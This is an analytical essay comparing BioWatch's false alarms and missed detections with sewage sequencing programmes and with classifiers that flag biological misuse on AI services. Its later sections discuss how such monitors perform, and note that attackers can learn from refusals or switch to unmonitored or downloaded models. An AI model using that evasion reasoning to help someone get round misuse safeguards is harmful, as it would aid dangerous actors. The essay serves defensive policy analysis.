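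### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the New York Times published "25 Years After the Anthrax Attacks, America Remains Vulnerable". Experts told the newspaper that the technology for detecting a biological attack was inefficient and outdated, and that the federal response was uncoordinated and underfunded. According to the article, earlier modernisation attempts ended for lack of funding. Jake Adler, quoted in the article, complained that compelling technology "just languishes". His company, Pilgrim, is developing faster detectors, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

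Mauroni replied within days that the article took a "soda straw" view. He thinks that preparing for a biological attack also involves prevention, protection and recovery, and that an old air sampler does not show how vulnerable the whole country is. A month earlier, Mauroni (2026), in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*, had similarly criticised a panel of health experts for discussing almost nothing but the medical response, when police, intelligence agencies and the military also matter.

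His reply accepts that BioWatch has "obvious flaws" and that money was a problem, because Congress declined to pay for improvements and deliberately held DHS back. But he blames DHS for failing to convince Congress that the improvements were needed. He recalls that Northrop Grumman once offered an improved version of BioWatch, which cost more, and says that DHS lacked the ability to test industry proposals adequately.

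The history of the replacements mostly supports Mauroni on this point. Congress paid for field tests of Gen-3, and DHS cancelled it after its own analysis found too little benefit for the price. The 2018 upgrade failed partly because its sensors raised too many false alarms. More money could have paid for better trials, but money alone would not have enabled the sensors to distinguish pollen from a pathogen. The Times is right that the system is old, however, since workers still collect the filters by hand.

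Mauroni also offers a reason why BioWatch has survived so much criticism. Nobody wanted to close a system that might one day detect an attack on a major city, because "then where would the blame fall?" He cites no official who admits to thinking this way, but the incentive is easy to see. An official who keeps the programme running risks little more than another critical audit. Closing it would save the government about $85 million a year, but the official responsible would get little credit for that and would be blamed if an attack followed, even if the detectors would have missed it.

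There is also a respectable case for keeping BioWatch. Over 50 years, it would cost about $4.25 billion. If one attack comes in that time, BioWatch has an 80% chance of detecting it, and detection would save 1,000 lives, the cost is about $5.3 million per life saved, which is within the range US regulators accept for safety rules. If the chance is 10% and detection would save 100 lives, the cost is $425 million per life saved. The evidence DHS gave GAO was not good enough to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

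## Does the BioWatch case apply to detecting AI-enabled misuse?

Few writers have used BioWatch as a warning, and nearly all of them were writing about biosurveillance, the monitoring of people or the environment for dangerous organisms. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on biosurveillance contrasts BioWatch, which tests for a list of pathogens, with a proposal to sequence everything in a sample. Mousa, in *Keeping Ahead of Contagion*, calls BioWatch too slow to prevent exposure and says its preset targets and fixed sites left blind spots. The Atlantic Council's *Saving Sisyphus* (2021) gives its warning through a fictional scenario in which BD21 sensors in Philadelphia raise false alarms daily for months and then miss an anthrax attack that kills six people. In the same scenario, a filter from an old BioWatch collector tests positive.

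Writers on AI policy often call for better outbreak detection but seldom discuss BioWatch. Bray, in *Biological Smoke Detectors*, and Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, both want governments or companies to invest in detection because of what AI may make possible, but neither mentions BioWatch. Nobody seems to have applied the case to monitors on AI services, so any lesson for them has to be inferred from the programme's history.

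### Sequencing without a list

PCR tests only for a fixed list of targets, which is a serious limit if AI helps people alter known pathogens or design new ones. The Center for Health Security's *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) puts PCR at one end of a range of methods and metagenomic sequencing at the other, where a laboratory breaks up all the genetic material in a sample and reads the fragments, whatever organism they came from.

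*A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium, 2021) proposed doing this with sewage and river water around the world. Software would compare the fragments with databases of known threats. To find unknown threats, it would cut the fragments into strings of about 30 to 40 letters, count each string at each site over time, and look for groups of strings that increase exponentially together. Even a pathogen unknown to science should produce that pattern as it spreads from person to person.

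Suppose a new virus accounts for one in ten billion fragments and doubles every week. A sample of a billion fragments will probably contain none of it. After ten weeks the virus is about a thousand times as common, and a sample of the same size should contain about 100 fragments of it.

This method would not replace BioWatch. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so the amount in sewage would not keep growing after a single release. The consortium was more worried about pandemics because it estimated that their worst-case tolls would be orders of magnitude higher. Untargeted sequencing is also usually less sensitive than PCR for any particular organism, so the consortium wanted laboratories to run targeted tests alongside it.

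### What the sewage has shown so far

The Observatory, now called SecureBio Detection, works with university laboratories and others in a network named CASPER. By October 2025, the network was processing sewage from twenty cities, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. In a March update, SecureBio (2026) reported that CASPER had released 1.3 trillion sequencing reads and detected measles 21 times. The first detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people.

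These researchers can check their system against real cases of natural disease, while BioWatch never had a real attack to check against. SecureBio says it can't state its sensitivity to measles until it knows how many monitored areas had cases that the sequencing missed. Doctors diagnose measles, so ordinary health records can help identify those areas. The researchers have also added engineered virus particles to raw sewage to see whether their software flags them. Both tests use real sewage, though neither shows how well the system would detect a real attacker's pathogen.

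The Nucleic Acid Observatory's methods still produce false alarms. One of its programs looks for fragments in which part of a known virus is joined to a sequence that does not belong there, a possible sign of genetic engineering. The Observatory's *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses* reports that the program examined 35 billion read pairs (each pair comes from the two ends of one fragment) and raised 14 alerts. Analysts quickly dismissed 13. The other was a real engineered sequence, derived from HIV and already known to science. Nobody was in danger, so a health official would consider all 14 false positives.

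That is one alert per 2.5 billion read pairs. CASPER typically reads about a billion pairs per sample, so two or three samples would produce an alert, compared with one BAR for every 18,000 BioWatch filters. But this comparison makes sequencing look worse than it is, because its alerts go to an analyst who can discard most of them in private, while a BAR sets off calls among health officials.

CASPER later found an engineered cytomegalovirus, which the researchers traced to vaccine development at one of the monitored sites. The detector had identified the organism correctly, as BioWatch did when a pathogen from local soil caused an alarm.

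As the volume of data grew, the flagged reads threatened to overwhelm SecureBio's reviewers. The organisation now gives frontier AI models the reads, a rubric and a search tool, and the models settle the clear cases. This has cut the human workload by about 80%. It also creates another point at which the system could miss a real threat, as BD21's algorithm would have done. SecureBio could measure how often the models miss threats by slipping known ones into the queue.

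CASPER is slower than BioWatch for now, taking at best seven days from collecting a sample to notifying a health department, against at most 36 hours for BioWatch. SecureBio sees a way to reach five days, and three with heavy investment. Grimm, who works at the Observatory, thinks a federal system costing up to $100 million a year could be much faster, sequencing nasal swabs from travellers within 24 hours and wastewater within 48. The part covering swabs at 20 airports would cost $44 million, and by Grimm's estimate it would detect a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. That estimate comes partly from simulations, so it deserves some of the caution that GAO applied to the BioWatch models.

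### A prize for finding the unknown

DHS is moving in the same direction. In May 2026 it asked industry how AI could improve biosurveillance and anomaly detection, and Wilkinson reports that its science directorate will hire people to lead a new programme. In September the directorate opened a competition, "Ready, Set…ID the Biothreat", with $999,990 in prizes. On November 17 the department announced eight finalists, teams from three universities and five companies (Newsroom America, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*, 2026). They are to write algorithms that find known, novel and unknown threats in metagenomic data without depending on a library of known organisms.

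The contest's last stage is a blinded validation, according to Camden's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (2026). If DHS hides threats in some of the data, it can count misses as well as false alarms, which the planned BD21 comparison could not do. However, the judges can only hide threats that somebody has thought of. The contest also leaves out the collector and the laboratory, so it will not test the whole detection chain.

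Background organisms may cause even more trouble than they did for BioWatch. The consortium cites surveys of waterways in which a large fraction of the sequences, sometimes the overwhelming majority, matched nothing in existing databases, so an algorithm that flags unfamiliar sequences would flag ordinary river water. Looking for sequences that are becoming more common narrows the search, but harmless microbes also multiply when the weather changes. McLaren (2026) points out in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that detection in sewage can depend less on who is sampled than on how much other microbes obscure the viruses.

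The Center for Health Security (2026) warns that health leaders have no standard framework for answering "Should I be worried?" and "What should I do?" when they receive a sequencing alert. BioWatch committees at least knew which disease an alarm referred to and which drugs might treat it, but an official who learns that an unknown sequence is doubling every week in the city's sewage may know neither.

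### From a flagged conversation to a decision

AI developers can try to detect misuse much earlier, while a person is still asking for help. A misuse classifier is a model that scores requests or answers for signs of dangerous use. When a score passes the developer's threshold, the service can refuse to answer. Staff may also review the conversation and warn the user, close the account or contact the authorities. Lowering the threshold flags more dangerous conversations but also more harmless ones.

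The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that all its members have outlined measures against misuse in their safety frameworks. The base-rate problem applies to any of those measures that rely on a classifier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles 100 million conversations a day, or 36.5 billion a year, and that 100 of the year's conversations involve someone preparing a biological attack. A classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. A slower, more careful model then rereads everything flagged and keeps the flag on 90% of the dangerous conversations. The share of the remaining flagged conversations that are dangerous depends on how many harmless ones it also keeps.

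| Stage | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations | Chance that one is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations in a year | 100 | 36.5 billion | 1 in 365 million |
| After the classifier | 90 | 36.5 million | 1 in 406,000 |
| After a second model that keeps 0.1% of the harmless ones | 81 | 36,500 | 1 in 450 |
| After a second model that keeps 5% of the harmless ones | 81 | 1.8 million | 1 in 22,500 |

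Human reviewers would receive about 100 conversations a day with the better second model and about 5,000 with the worse one. Even a good model may send them closer to 5,000, because the conversations the classifier wrongly flags will often come from virologists, medical students and novelists, and will look suspicious to the second model too. BioWatch's verification round had the same weakness, because a close relative of *Francisella* could match more than one of its assays.

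### Where the comparison holds

Nobody knows how often to expect a real case. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore where participants found no good explanation for the near-total absence of biological attacks. They also doubted that AI would enable individuals or small apocalyptic groups to build a usable weapon, since production, storage and delivery all take skill. Grimm is more worried, citing a test on which frontier models outperformed most expert virologists. If AI made attacks ten times as common, the base-rate problem would shrink, and the chance that a BioWatch alarm was real in the earlier illustration would rise from 1 in 780 to about 1 in 80.

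Misses are as hard to count on an AI service as in a city. Developers can write dangerous test requests and measure how many the classifier catches, but these requests are substitutes, like the killed bacteria at Dugway, and may differ from what a real attacker would type. Checking unflagged conversations at random would not help much either, because with the numbers above, reviewers would find an average of 0.0003 dangerous ones per million checked.

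A classifier also depends on which threats its designers anticipated. It is more flexible than a PCR primer because it can recognise a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording. But developers still choose its subjects and training examples, and they could easily overlook a route to an attack that no expert has considered.

### Where it breaks down

False-positive rates are far easier to measure on an AI service than on BioWatch. BioWatch would take 137 years to process the 30 million cases needed to check the rate that DHS required of Gen-3, while the imaginary service would handle that many in about seven hours. Because real attackers are rare, the developer could count every flag as a false positive and still get nearly the right rate.

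Systems that detect AI misuse can also be updated faster than BioWatch. More than four years passed after the Denver alarm before DHS added assays that could tell harmless *Francisella* from the dangerous kind. An AI developer can retrain a classifier, run it on stored conversations as far as its privacy rules allow, and compare it with the old version before anyone depends on it.

The most important difference is how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a user the equivalent of $1 in wasted time. When 1 flag in 406,000 is real, refusing every flagged request is worthwhile if stopping one dangerous conversation is worth more than $406,000, which seems plausible for a catastrophic attack. At the same odds, evacuating after every alarm, at $10 million each time, would be worthwhile only if the benefit in the one real case exceeded about $4 trillion. So a classifier can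 be useful even when nearly all its alarms are false, if the automatic response is mild. This reasoning does not apply to reporting a user to the police, where a mistake could do lasting harm to an innocent person. The $1 estimate also leaves out researchers whose work depends on the answers.

An attacker will probably hold many conversations, whereas an aerosol cloud may pass a collector only once. If the classifier had an independent 30% chance of catching each conversation, it would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since one person tends to ask in similar ways. Repetition also makes innocent users more likely to be flagged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a biologist who holds 1,000 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

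Monitors on AI services are worse off than BioWatch in at least one respect. Soil bacteria did not try to avoid BioWatch's assays, but people who want dangerous help can learn from refusals, so a monitor may become less sensitive after launch than the developer measured beforehand. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence* raises a similar worry about biosurveillance, that the AI methods that find anomalies could also help adversaries hide them.

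The other respect is coverage. A developer can monitor its own service, but not a rival's service or a model that someone has downloaded to their own computer. If monitored services handled 60% of attackers' conversations and caught 90% of those, they would catch 54% overall. Monitored services could handle a much smaller share of attackers' conversations than of ordinary users', because attackers can choose a service or model that isn't monitored. BioWatch also had gaps between its collectors, but an attacker couldn't plan to use those gaps without knowing where the collectors were.

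### How far to rely on detection

Bray, who ran information technology for the government's bioterrorism preparedness programme during the 2001 anthrax attacks, argues that the coverage gap is a reason to use physical sensors. Bray expects restrictions on AI to push malicious users towards unregulated models. Sewage and air monitoring would work whichever model an attacker had used, and would also detect natural outbreaks. Bray compares these monitors to smoke detectors, which cities adopted without banning matches.

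The argument about coverage is strong, but the comparison with smoke detectors makes detection look easier than it is. Fires are common enough to show which smoke detectors work, and people who hear one know to leave the building. BioWatch had neither advantage. Bray cites a June 2026 air-quality alert at the Pentagon, which officials later found to be harmless, as an example of the approach's value. A single building can tolerate an occasional mistake like that much more easily than a city can.

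Early detection helps more against a contagious disease than against anthrax. If cases double every three days, acting nine days sooner means acting when there are one-eighth as many cases. Mousa describes a simulation of COVID-19 testing in which a test that caught 60% of infections within hours did about as well as a perfect test that took three days. A fast detector that misses many infections may therefore still be worth having against a contagious disease.

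Monitoring has also succeeded. In 2013, the consortium recounts, Israel's programme found poliovirus in sewage from the town of Rahat. Health workers began a mass vaccination, and no child developed paralysis. But the programme tested for one known virus that already had a vaccine. A newly engineered virus would have no vaccine, so officials would have to begin with measures such as isolation and travel limits, based on a signal they had never seen before.

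The Belfer Center considers current outbreak detection too reactive for AI-enabled threats, and proposes air sampling and sequencing among the remedies. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), asks for investment in AI-enabled surveillance, safeguards on AI models, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Combining measures is sensible when nobody can establish how well any of them works. If model safeguards alone would stop half of all attempts, and sensors alone would catch half in time, a quarter would get through, assuming the two fail independently. But an attacker skilled enough to defeat the safeguards is probably also better than most at avoiding the sensors, so the true share would be higher.
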